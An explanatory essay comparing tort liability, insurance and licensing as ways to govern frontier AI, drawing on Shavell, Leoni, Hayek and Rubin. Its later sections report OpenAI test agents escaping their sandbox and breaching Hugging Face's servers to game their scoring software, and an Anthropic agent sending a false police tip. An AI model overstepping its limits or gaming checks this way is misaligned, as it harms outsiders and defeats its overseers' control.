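# Liability, insurance and courts as alternatives to licensing frontier AI

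## What is the difference between licensing AI and holding its makers liable?

Proposals to govern AI through liability would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause but let them build and release those systems without government approval. The main alternative is licensing, which would require developers to get that approval before training or releasing a model. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build at great cost.

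The law applies both licensing and liability to drivers. They have to pass a test and hold a license before driving on the road, and they have to pay for the injury if they carelessly hurt a cyclist. Lawyers call the license an ex ante control, because it applies before any harm occurs. The duty to pay is ex post liability, because a court enforces it after the harm.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a licensing regime as one in which companies must seek regulators' permission for certain activities, such as developing or deploying AI systems that are especially likely to threaten national security. Licensing is the strictest form of safety regulation. An agency can also write standards, inspect companies and fine violators without approving anything in advance. A licensing official has to judge a model on a forecast of what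 it might do, while a court in a liability case judges the developer's conduct with evidence of an actual injury, but only after the injury has happened.

### The legal terms

Ex post liability for accidents belongs to tort law, which lets people who suffer harm seek compensation in court from whoever is responsible. In the United States and other English-speaking countries, most tort law is common law, which judges develop case by case, rather than statutes or agency rules. It covers new technologies by default, so a victim can sue over harm caused by AI even if no AI legislation has been passed. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main way frontier AI is governed until legislators put stronger regulation in place.

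Under **negligence**, people are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading text messages has to pay, but one who was sober, attentive and within the speed limit does not. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell calls negligence the dominant form of liability.

**Strict liability** is liability for harm however careful the defendant was. If a demolition crew's blast sends a rock through a neighbor's roof, the crew pays for the roof even if it took every precaution. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, which stay highly risky despite reasonable care. Blasting is the usual example, and keeping wild animals is another.

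The choice between the two rules affects how much people do an activity as well as how carefully they do it. Careful drivers still cause some accidents, but under negligence they do not pay for them, so they have no reason to drive less to avoid them. The demolition crew pays for every accident it causes, so it has a reason to blast less often. Shavell extends the point to any behavior that courts find hard to write into a standard of care. His dictionary entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008) gives the example of research and development, which is a large part of what a frontier AI company does.

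**Compensatory damages** are money to cover the victim's loss, such as the price of replacing a smashed car window. **Punitive damages** are money beyond that, meant to punish or deter. The standard economic argument for them is that wrongdoers who usually escape liability would otherwise pay for only part of the harm they do. If a firm dumps toxic waste at night and victims trace only one dumping in four to it, compensatory damages make it pay for a quarter of the harm on average. Total damages of four times the harm in the cases that reach court raise the average to the full amount.

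**Causation** is the link between what the defendant did and what the victim suffered. A surgeon who botches an operation is not liable for the patient's death if the patient would have died even after a perfect operation. When the facts are uncertain, courts have traditionally required a probability above 50 percent that the defendant caused the loss. If a company is confident that the probability will stay below that threshold in every case, liability gives it no incentive to take care, even if it causes a good deal of harm in total.

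**Insurance** moves a loss to someone else in exchange for a premium. A driver pays a few hundred or a few thousand dollars a year, and the insurer pays if the driver injures a cyclist. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) notes that auto insurers commonly give discounts for safe driving. They have good reason to, because people tend to take less care once someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

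### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) is the standard economic comparison of the two methods. In Shavell's analysis, the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought existing practice fitted this analysis fairly well, because societies leave typical torts to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. The analysis did not cover AI, but the same factors apply to it.

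Liability has the advantage when the people who run an activity understand its dangers, and the cost of reducing them, better than an official could. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows that firms posing less than the average risk then have to spend too much on care, while the most dangerous firms can spend too little. Under liability, firms that expect to pay for harm adjust their spending to their own circumstances.

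This seems to favor liability for frontier AI, since most of the expertise is inside the companies. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who advocates liability, argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that nobody in government needs to know which steps would make a system safe, because the prospect of paying damages gives the companies a reason to find out. He adds that the leading labs do not really know how to build safe systems either. Ramakrishnan, however, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, so liability could erode the knowledge that makes it attractive.

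The advantage is also larger under strict liability than under negligence, because the court only has to measure the harm. To find a developer negligent, a court must decide what reasonable care would have been. That is much the same technical question a licensing agency would face, though the court has an accident to learn from. On balance, the difference in knowledge is still a reason to prefer liability for frontier AI, but a less clear one than for, say, a factory whose managers have run the same machines for thirty years.

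*Ability to pay.* Regulation has the advantage when a firm could do more harm than it can pay for, and the advantage grows with the severity of the harm. An inspector can order a poor firm to install a safety device as easily as a rich one, but a court cannot collect money a firm does not have. This hardly matters when a large AI developer causes modest harm, because it can pay a judgment of a few million dollars out of its ordinary funds. But Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law gives a company no financial reason to take proper care against harms whose damages would exceed its capitalization.

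*Escape from suit.* Some injurers are never sued, because nobody can trace the harm to them or because it is spread so thinly that no single victim finds suing worthwhile. Both problems are common with AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. A company that adapted the model and a user who misused it may also stand between the original developer and the injury. Damage to elections or to the quality of public information may give nobody a claim, since tort law mainly covers physical injury and property damage. These problems favor regulation, though probably less for a single conspicuous disaster, which investigators would work hard to trace, than for many small frauds.

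*Administrative cost.* Liability costs little when harm is rare, because courts and lawyers cost money only when someone sues, while an agency has to pay its inspectors every year. Lawsuits themselves are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and related costs use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Administrative cost favors liability for frontier AI only slightly, because an agency supervising a handful of developers would need few inspectors, and its budget would be small compared with the harms at issue. Courts are also slow for a field that changes by the month. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can come years or even decades after a claim is filed.

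Of the four factors, a firm's ability to pay matters most for the largest harms. Saving on inspectors' salaries cannot make up for a firm having no reason to prevent a disaster.

### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company that cannot pay the damages it might owe is judgment-proof. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because the injurer loses $30,000 either way.

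Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. A $300 million precaution would cut the chance to half a percent. Expected harm is the harm multiplied by its probability, and the firm's expected payment is the most it can pay multiplied by the same probability.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
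|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected payment by the firm | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

Society gains $500 million from a precaution that costs $300 million, so the firm ought to take it. But the precaution would save the firm only $50 million, so the firm skips it. The firm does this without malice, even though it has estimated the danger correctly and the court would award full damages.

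In Shavell's notation, let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. The best outcome for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A firm with assets *y* that faces a lawsuit with probability *q* if it does harm minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min{*h*, *y*}, where min{*h*, *y*} is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The table assumes that a lawsuit is certain, so *q* is 1. If the firm had an even chance of escaping suit, the precaution would save it only $25 million. Punitive damages could correct for the chance of escape if the firm could pay them, but a firm with $10 billion in assets loses no more from a $200 billion verdict than from a $100 billion one.

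Some AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but the choice depends on how large the firm's worth, the possible harm and the price of the precaution are relative to one another. A firm worth $100 billion that faces a possible harm of $1 trillion and a precaution priced at $3 billion would make the same choice for the same reason.

The problem is somewhat milder under negligence. Under strict liability, the precaution only lowers the chance of having to pay, so the firm in the example would need $60 billion in assets before half a percent of them equaled the $300 million cost. Under negligence, if the court accepts the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing, and the victims bear the remaining risk. The firm then avoids the whole 1 percent chance of ruin, so $30 billion in assets is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. With $10 billion, the firm skips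 the precaution under both rules.

Limited assets can also lead a company to go ahead with an activity whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. In Shavell's example, an electric utility has only a hundred million dollars to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Likewise, if the AI developer expected to earn $400 million from the release and pay only $100 million for the harm, it would proceed. If those earnings were the only benefit, society would be accepting $1 billion in expected harm for a $400 million gain.

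Such a firm is also unlikely to buy full insurance voluntarily. Full coverage at a fair price would cost $1 billion, and nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses that the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. Compulsory insurance might restore the missing incentive to take care if insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends a narrow mandate of this kind for frontier AI.

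Another remedy Shavell discusses is to tax the risk itself, before any accident. A firm that could never pay $100 billion in damages could pay a tax of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. The precaution would then cut its tax bill by $500 million, so the firm would buy it. But officials would have to know that the risk was 1 percent and that the precaution halved it, and liability was attractive because they would not need to know such things.

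If the model could do $1 trillion in damage, the same precaution would be worth $5 billion to society, and if it could do $10 trillion, $50 billion. The precaution would still be worth only $50 million to a $10 billion firm. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people, where compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. He also considers disasters that would leave no working courts or no one to sue.

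## Why do some people prefer courts to a licensing agency?

Many people who prefer courts to a licensing agency distrust rules that legislators and officials write in advance, on any subject. They think judges arrive at better rules by settling one dispute at a time. The Italian lawyer Bruno Leoni and the economist Friedrich Hayek set out the best-known versions of this theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Both also described cases where it fails, and frontier AI may be one.

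### How judges find rules

Leoni (1961) argues in *Freedom and the Law* that the Romans and the English treated law as something to discover rather than enact. He compares the Roman jurists and English judges who discovered it to scientific experts.

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek describes judges as discovering rules that people already follow. Suppose the grain merchants in a port have always let buyers inspect a cargo before paying, though nobody wrote this down. One merchant refuses an inspection, and the buyer goes to court. In Hayek's account, the judge asks what the buyer could reasonably expect, given how merchants in that port usually behave. If everyone there counts on an inspection, the judge puts the practice into words, and later merchants and buyers can rely on the ruling.

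Where custom gives no clear answer, the judge has to supply a new rule that fits the existing ones. Nobody can foresee all its effects. For example, if a rule requiring grain inspections leads to disputes over who pays for grain that spoils during the wait, another court has to settle them, so the rules improve by trial and error.

Leoni argues that judges face three restraints that legislators don't. Judges act only when someone brings them a dispute, their decisions mainly bind the people in it, and they must consider how other judges decided similar cases. A bad ruling should therefore do less damage than a bad statute, which binds everyone at once. Leoni also compares legislators to the directors of a planned economy. Economists such as Ludwig von Mises had argued that planners cannot know supply and demand without market prices. He thinks legislators are just as ignorant of the millions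 of dealings their rules affect.

An AI licensing agency would be open to the same criticism, because it would have to set conditions on a general-purpose model before anyone knew how hospitals, banks and law firms would use it. A court could wait until a hospital had a dispute with the supplier of a faulty diagnostic model, and then ask what each could reasonably expect of the other.

However, frontier AI has few settled practices for a judge to discover. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Hayek himself thought that case law could adapt too slowly to entirely new circumstances. He also called it a sort of "one-way street", because a judge who abandons an established rule disappoints the people who relied on it. Legislators can change a rule more fairly, since people can learn of a new statute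 before it applies to them.

Gabriel Weil advocates liability but has a similar worry. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he says the common law method works well when things move slowly. But courts cannot announce their policies beforehand. If AI advances very fast, developers may make their most important decisions before any court has ruled on a comparable case. He therefore sees a good deal of room for legislation to clarify the rules.

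Leoni accepts legislation where people want a definite rule but have not yet agreed on what it should be, and frontier AI seems to fit that description. Others doubt his theory more generally. According to Econlib (2017), the economist Arnold Kling thinks modern society, with so many people and kinds of dealings, is too complex for it. Econlib also reports that some participants in a discussion of Leoni's work called "discovered" law an ideological cover for law that judges make up. Leoni admits that judges may substitute their own will in obscure cases, and that supreme courts can impose their members' views much as a legislature does.

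### Why inefficient rules might disappear

Economists later tried to explain how judge-made law could improve even if judges had no special wisdom. They call a rule for accidents efficient if it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, by Depoorter and Rubin, traces the explanation to two 1977 papers, one by Paul Rubin and one by George Priest.

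Rubin started from the fact that most disputes end in a settlement. Only a decided case can change the law, so the rules that change are the ones people fight over in court.

Suppose the law says that railroads owe farmers nothing when sparks from an engine set fire to crops. Spark arresters would cost the railroads $100,000 a year and prevent $300,000 in fire damage. The rule is inefficient because it gives the railroads no reason to install the arresters. A farmers' association is considering a test case that has a one-in-four chance of overturning the rule. Over ten years, a win would save the farmers $3 million and cost the railroads $1 million. A trial would cost each side $100,000.

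The farmers expect to gain $650,000 from a trial, which is a quarter of $3 million, less $100,000 in legal costs. The railroads expect to lose $350,000, which is a quarter of $1 million, plus $100,000 in legal costs. The railroads will not pay more than $350,000 to settle, and the farmers will not accept less than $650,000, so the case goes to trial.

If the law already makes railroads pay for the fires, the railroads want to change it. With the same odds and costs, they expect to gain only $150,000 from a trial, while the farmers expect to lose $850,000. Both sides do better by settling, so the efficient rule stays in place.

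| | Railroads owe nothing | Railroads pay for fires |
|---|---|---|
| Side that wants a new rule | Farmers | Railroads |
| What that side expects to gain from a trial | $650,000 | $150,000 |
| What the other side expects to lose | $350,000 | $850,000 |
| Likely result | Trial | Settlement |

The example leaves out the damages in the case itself, which would add the same amount to both sides. It also assumes that the two sides cannot agree to fit the arresters and share the savings, perhaps because neither can speak for everyone future fires would affect.

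Rubin's mechanism works only if the parties care about future cases, but Priest's works even if they don't. An inefficient rule leads to costlier accidents, so each dispute is about more money. Two people who disagree about their chances in court will usually settle a $5,000 claim, because legal fees would take most of it, but they may well go to court over $500,000.

Court-made rules could become more efficient even if judges decided cases by tossing a coin, as long as inefficient rules reached court more often. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rules, half are efficient. Each year one in five of the inefficient rules reaches court, compared with one in twenty of the efficient ones, and judges replace a random half of the rules that get there with their opposites. In the first year, about 50 inefficient rules become efficient and 12 or 13 efficient rules become inefficient. The mix stops changing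 at 800 efficient rules and 200 inefficient ones, when 20 move in each direction every year.

Rubin (1982) later limited his own argument in *Common Law and Statute Law*. The law moves toward efficiency if both sides have a substantial interest in future cases. If neither side has such an interest, nobody has a reason to fight over the rule, so it stays. If only one side does, the law comes to favor that side whether or not the result is efficient, because that side can spend more on lawyers and wait for a case that suits it.

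An AI developer would appear in court repeatedly, while most victims would sue only once. In Rubin's model, precedents would then gradually come to favor developers. Plaintiffs' lawyers push the other way because they earn more when liability expands, and Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, attributes the shape of modern American tort law to them. There is no particular reason to expect these pressures to balance at the efficient rule.

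By 1998 Rubin had concluded that the evolutionary models failed to explain why the common law would be efficient. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested the models directly, using 461 state appellate decisions from 1970 to 2005 that dealt with the economic loss rule in construction disputes. The rule limits tort suits over purely financial losses. Contrary to the models, the law never settled at a stable point, and it evolved differently in different states. This is only one rule, but courts had far more cases to learn from than they are likely to get for any serious kind of AI accident.

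Catastrophes are so rare that courts would have few chances to correct an inefficient rule about them. In the coin-tossing example, an inefficient rule lasts ten years on average, but it would last a hundred if a relevant case arose only once every fifty years. Courts could learn from smaller AI accidents in the meantime, for instance about how developers should test their systems, but they would learn less about a kind of failure that had not happened yet.

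### Knowledge, capture and delay

Hayek's followers often favor courts because of the knowledge that judges can use. Christainsen's *Law as a Discovery Procedure* describes the argument that judges, by relying on customs and precedents, draw on knowledge scattered among millions of people. The usual argument about AI relies instead on what a few developers know about their own systems. An agency could at least question those few companies, whereas no planner could question everyone in an economy.

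Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own partly "perverse" because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks, and he fears that lawsuits will discourage them from looking. He wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

Courts have a knowledge problem too. Rubin recounts the political economist Peter Aranson's argument that a judge who tried to work out the efficient rule would have to make the same impossible calculations as a central planner. Judges and juries also have to learn the technical facts from the evidence in a lawsuit, while an agency can hire specialists. Depoorter and Rubin cite experiments in which federal magistrate judges showed many of the same biases as lay people, including hindsight bias, the tendency to see an accident as more predictable once it has happened. In a negligence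 case, this bias could count against a developer that took a sensible risk. The problem is smaller under strict liability.

Courts can still be useful in technical fields. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, tells Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

One reason is the risk of regulatory capture, in which the companies an agency supervises gain control over its decisions. Established AI developers might, for example, press for license conditions that they already meet and a new competitor cannot afford. Bruno Leoni saw a similar danger in legislatures, where groups too small to win a vote trade favors until they have a majority, at the expense of whoever is left out. According to the Cato Institute's *Bruno Leoni's Lesson*, judge-made law filters such demands, partly because courts deal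 only with actual disputes.

Rubin doubts that courts are so different, because interest groups can pay for lawsuits as well as lobbyists. He thinks the common law has a good reputation because most of it developed when interest groups were expensive to organize. Many statutes from that period were also efficient. New York's laws of 1827 and 1828, for example, simplified feudal forms of landholding and made land easier to sell. Judges now face political pressure too, and Depoorter and Rubin cite research linking party contributions to partisan voting by elected judges. But a judge deciding one case has less to offer an interest group than an agency that controls who may sell a product. The capture argument is a better reason to worry about licensing than to trust courts.

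Some people prefer courts because licensing delays safe products along with dangerous ones while officials examine them, and people who would have benefited go without. Under liability, a company can release a product as soon as it is willing to pay for any harm the product causes. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favors responses to AI's risks that do not shut down innovation. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues for relying on existing law on the website of the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* also opposes special liability rules, and recommends holding organizations responsible for fraud, discrimination or negligence in the same way whether a person or a machine caused it.

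Liability can delay products too. In *The Real AI Fear* (*The Wall Street Journal*, 2026), the columnist Andy Kessler argues that liability pushes companies toward safety much more effectively than regulation does. His example is a kind of self-driving car in which the driver can read a book but has to be ready to take over. Germany approved such systems from BMW and Mercedes in 2024, and both companies paused them in 2026, citing costs. Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash. If he is right, fear of lawsuits held back a product that officials had already approved, though it may also have prevented accidents.

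Some people who support liability don't think it removes the need for regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause. But he objects to people on what he calls the "technolibertarian right", such as the investor Joe Lonsdale, who treat this as an argument against regulation. Some opponents of a new agency also want to limit liability. The White House's March 2026 framework rejects a new AI agency and, The Fulcrum reports, urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability.

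### Dean Ball's objection to tort law

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and worries about overregulation, sees tort law as part of that danger. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he points out that judges, juries and legal scholars built the American system of strict liability largely without a vote by legislatures or the public. Leoni would have counted that in its favor, but Ball thinks it means a few court decisions could impose heavy costs on the AI industry and only new legislation could undo them.

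Software companies have mostly escaped tort law so far. They disclaim liability in their terms of service, and plaintiffs have struggled to show what counts as reasonable care in writing software. Ball doubts that this protection will last for AI. He also thinks liability holds back innovation, and notes that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media all developed with some protection from lawsuits.

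His other complaint is that tort law is unpredictable. He describes "casino dynamics", in which only the luckiest people win large settlements. He expects any limit on liability to erode as courts stretch its definitions. But his own account of legal history includes a change that narrowed liability. For several decades, manufacturers could face strict liability for a dangerous design. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose guidance judges often follow, adopted a test that is closer to negligence and weighs a design's risks against its usefulness.

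Ball, a critic of tort law, considers three replacements for it. One is a regulator, either a government agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like FINRA, which oversees securities brokers. Developers who accepted regulation would get a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability if they met the regulator's conditions, or at least firm limits on what they could owe. Many supporters of liability hope to avoid this kind of agency, and Ball himself lists the politics of centralized regulators as the plan's most obvious drawback.

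Another possibility is a safe harbor for companies that follow industry best practices, written by the companies themselves or a standards body. A startup with a different approach to safety could ignore those practices, release its product anyway and rely on liability insurance, so a safe harbor would hinder new products less than a licensing requirement would.

Ball proposes replacing most tort claims with contracts between AI developers and their business customers, with each side using its own AI system to negotiate the terms. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation if its software failed, but offer a hospital less, because mistakes there could do more harm. Lawmakers could set minimum standards for the contracts, as they do for insurance policies, and require developers to publish basic information about how they trained and tested their models. Companies that took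 part would be shielded from tort claims.

Contracts suit people who can bargain with each other, but a pedestrian run over by an AI-controlled truck never agreed to anything. One reader of the essay objected that the central question in the liability debate is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger. Ball's contracts could include payments to third parties, but the stranger would have had no say in the amount, and the shield could prevent them from suing for more.

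Ball concedes that the contracts would probably not cover catastrophes, such as an accidental pandemic from a drug company's work with an AI scientist. He does not think ordinary liability would do much better, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses rather than spend money to prevent them. He suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's as a long-term solution. He would also consider having a regulator or a standards body write technical standards that deal only with catastrophic risks.

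## Would current law make an AI developer pay?

The Trump administration is counting on existing liability law to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI policy lead, think existing law works better than new rules would. Existing law covers some injuries from chatbots, but it is much less clear that anyone would have to pay if an AI system harmed strangers and nobody meant it to.

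### The Hugging Face breach

The best test case so far is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity problems. The models were running as agents, meaning they could take many steps without a person approving each one. They got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study it. The groups concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's scoring software worked so that they could trick it.

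The attack on Hugging Face began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly on July 21.

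The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into an account at another service. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the software it distributes or copied its databases in bulk. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the agents could have taken other data without leaving evidence in the logs.

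In August OpenAI disclosed that it had missed earlier warnings. Around the end of May, one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

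Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating the break-in and securing its systems again. It could try four kinds of claim.

| Claim | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss that tort law covers | Few settled standards, and a mostly financial loss |
| Product liability | OpenAI supplied a defective product that did the harm | OpenAI kept the main model in-house |
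| Abnormally dangerous activity | Testing such agents stays highly risky even with reasonable care | Courts look for a risk of physical harm |
| Computer-crime statute | OpenAI intentionally entered Hugging Face's computers | Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in |

### Negligence

Negligence is the most promising claim. Plaintiffs rarely have evidence like the June 27 alarm, when OpenAI's own staff looked at a warning and let the test continue. OpenAI has also written that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

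OpenAI could not easily blame anyone else, because it built and ran the agents. Liability will be harder to assign in most cases. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the developer and the business that deploys a model both shape its behavior, and that there are few precedents on which of them has to pay.

Hugging Face would still have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. The cybersecurity firm IANS found that OpenAI's account of the breach left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt, according to *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Anthropic and Meta said after the breach that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so OpenAI could argue that its precautions were normal. But courts usually treat industry custom as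 evidence of reasonable care rather than proof, so a jury could decide that the whole industry had been careless.

Plaintiffs would also have to prove causation. In his Noema essay, Gabriel Weil writes that AI developers are liable under current law only if they skip well-established precautions that plaintiffs can prove would have prevented the harm. Stopping the test on June 27 might well have prevented an attack that began on July 8. But OpenAI could reply that security teams get many alarms and that no established practice requires them to halt work after each one.

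Hugging Face's tort claim may also fail under the economic loss rule, which can block claims for purely financial harm. If most of the cost was staff time and new security work, Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that taking control of a server counts as damaging property. It might have a separate claim for breach of contract, because OpenAI was its customer, but most victims of a runaway agent would have no contract with the developer.

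### Product liability

Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, even to people who did not buy it. If a car's brakes fail because of a bad design and the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the carmaker. Plaintiffs can base a claim on a manufacturing mistake, a dangerous design or a missing warning.

Product liability fits the Hugging Face breach poorly because it applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products. OpenAI says the main intruder was a research model that it used only internally, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, was also involved.

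Because of this distinction, a victim could find it easier to bring a product claim over a model that a developer had made safer and sold than over a riskier one it had kept for internal use. OpenAI, for example, says that models in internal tests ran without the same safeguards as its public ones.

If a customer's agent had broken into Hugging Face using a model that OpenAI sold, a court would first have to decide whether software is a product. Courts have begun to consider this question in cases about chatbots.

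### Abnormally dangerous activity

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argues that American courts should hold AI developers to the existing strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which lawyers also call ultrahazardous. By the developers' own account, he argues, their models are getting better at breaking into computers, while guardrails are bound to be imperfect, so some risk remains however careful the developer is, as with blasting.

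This would spare courts from defining reasonable care. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the company using it could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. He also notes that state legislatures could adopt the rule without waiting for Congress.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, whereas the breach involved stolen data and financial loss. He thinks courts could stretch the rule, especially where a cyberattack could also injure people, for example by disabling a hospital's equipment.

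Courts also tend not to treat activities in common use as abnormally dangerous. This would count against applying the label to AI as a whole, since more than a billion people use it. Far fewer people run hundreds of agents on hacking problems with reduced safeguards, so Hugging Face would do better to describe the activity narrowly.

Hugging Face's negligence claim could hurt its case for strict liability. To prove negligence, it would argue that ordinary care would have stopped the agents, while for strict liability it would argue that serious danger remains even with ordinary care. Lawyers can make both arguments in the same lawsuit, but the missed warnings support the negligence claim and weaken the one for strict liability.

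### The computer-crime statute

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prosecutors can bring charges and victims with large enough losses can sue. The law applies to people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. Stanciuc notes that intent is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own.

Hugging Face could easily show that it had not given permission. The statute also requires a deliberate entry, though not malice, and Hugging Face has no obvious evidence of one. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he strongly believes there was no malicious intent. Letting the test continue after the June alarm may have been reckless, but it was not a decision to enter another company's computers.

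If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to get a better score on a work assignment, the employee would probably have committed a crime, and a court might hold OpenAI responsible as the employer. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a crime for which someone else might be held responsible. The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh similarly argues that current AI systems cannot take on legal duties, hold property or bear responsibility themselves, according to the abstract of his article in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026).

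Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, worries that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This could happen if a developer watched its agents closely and followed the industry's best practices, but an agent still broke into a hospital's network. The negligence claim would fail because the developer was careful, and the hacking claim would fail because nobody intended the break-in. Unless a court extended strict liability, the hospital would have to bear the cost. The Hugging Face breach is a less clear example because the missed warnings give the company a plausible negligence claim. Weil calls for changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), and several bills in Congress would make some.

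*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the common scholarly view that AI makes existing liability rules inadequate, calling it "technological exceptionalism". Courts could also treat whatever an AI system does as the company's own act.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves, and called the summaries an expression of Google's business. The ruling does not bind American courts, and it concerned summaries that Google had decided to publish, whereas OpenAI had not decided to enter Hugging Face's servers.

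### Anthropic's agents

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed two incidents involving an internal research agent, which it said was not a frontier model. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, reports that the agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent left parts of the applications blank, so officials never processed them, and the police flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic told the authorities months after the incidents, apparently because it had only recently found them in its logs.

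Nobody could recover much in court for this, because a negligence claim requires a loss and the agent wasted at most a few minutes of officials' time. But if detectives had believed the tip, they might have arrested an innocent person. To sue Anthropic, that person would have had to find out that an AI agent sent the tip, which Anthropic itself did not know at the time.

Hugging Face also needed the developer's help. It caught the intruder but couldn't identify it until OpenAI came forward. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil writes that he expects harm from AI to be fairly easy to trace to particular systems and companies. These incidents suggest that it often will be, but only after the developer has checked its own records and told someone.

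Liability gives a company little reason to volunteer that information. Eastland reports that on October 9 a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify a penalty. The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, yet it was in effect asking for a reporting rule, which victims would need in some form before they could sue.

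### The chatbot lawsuits

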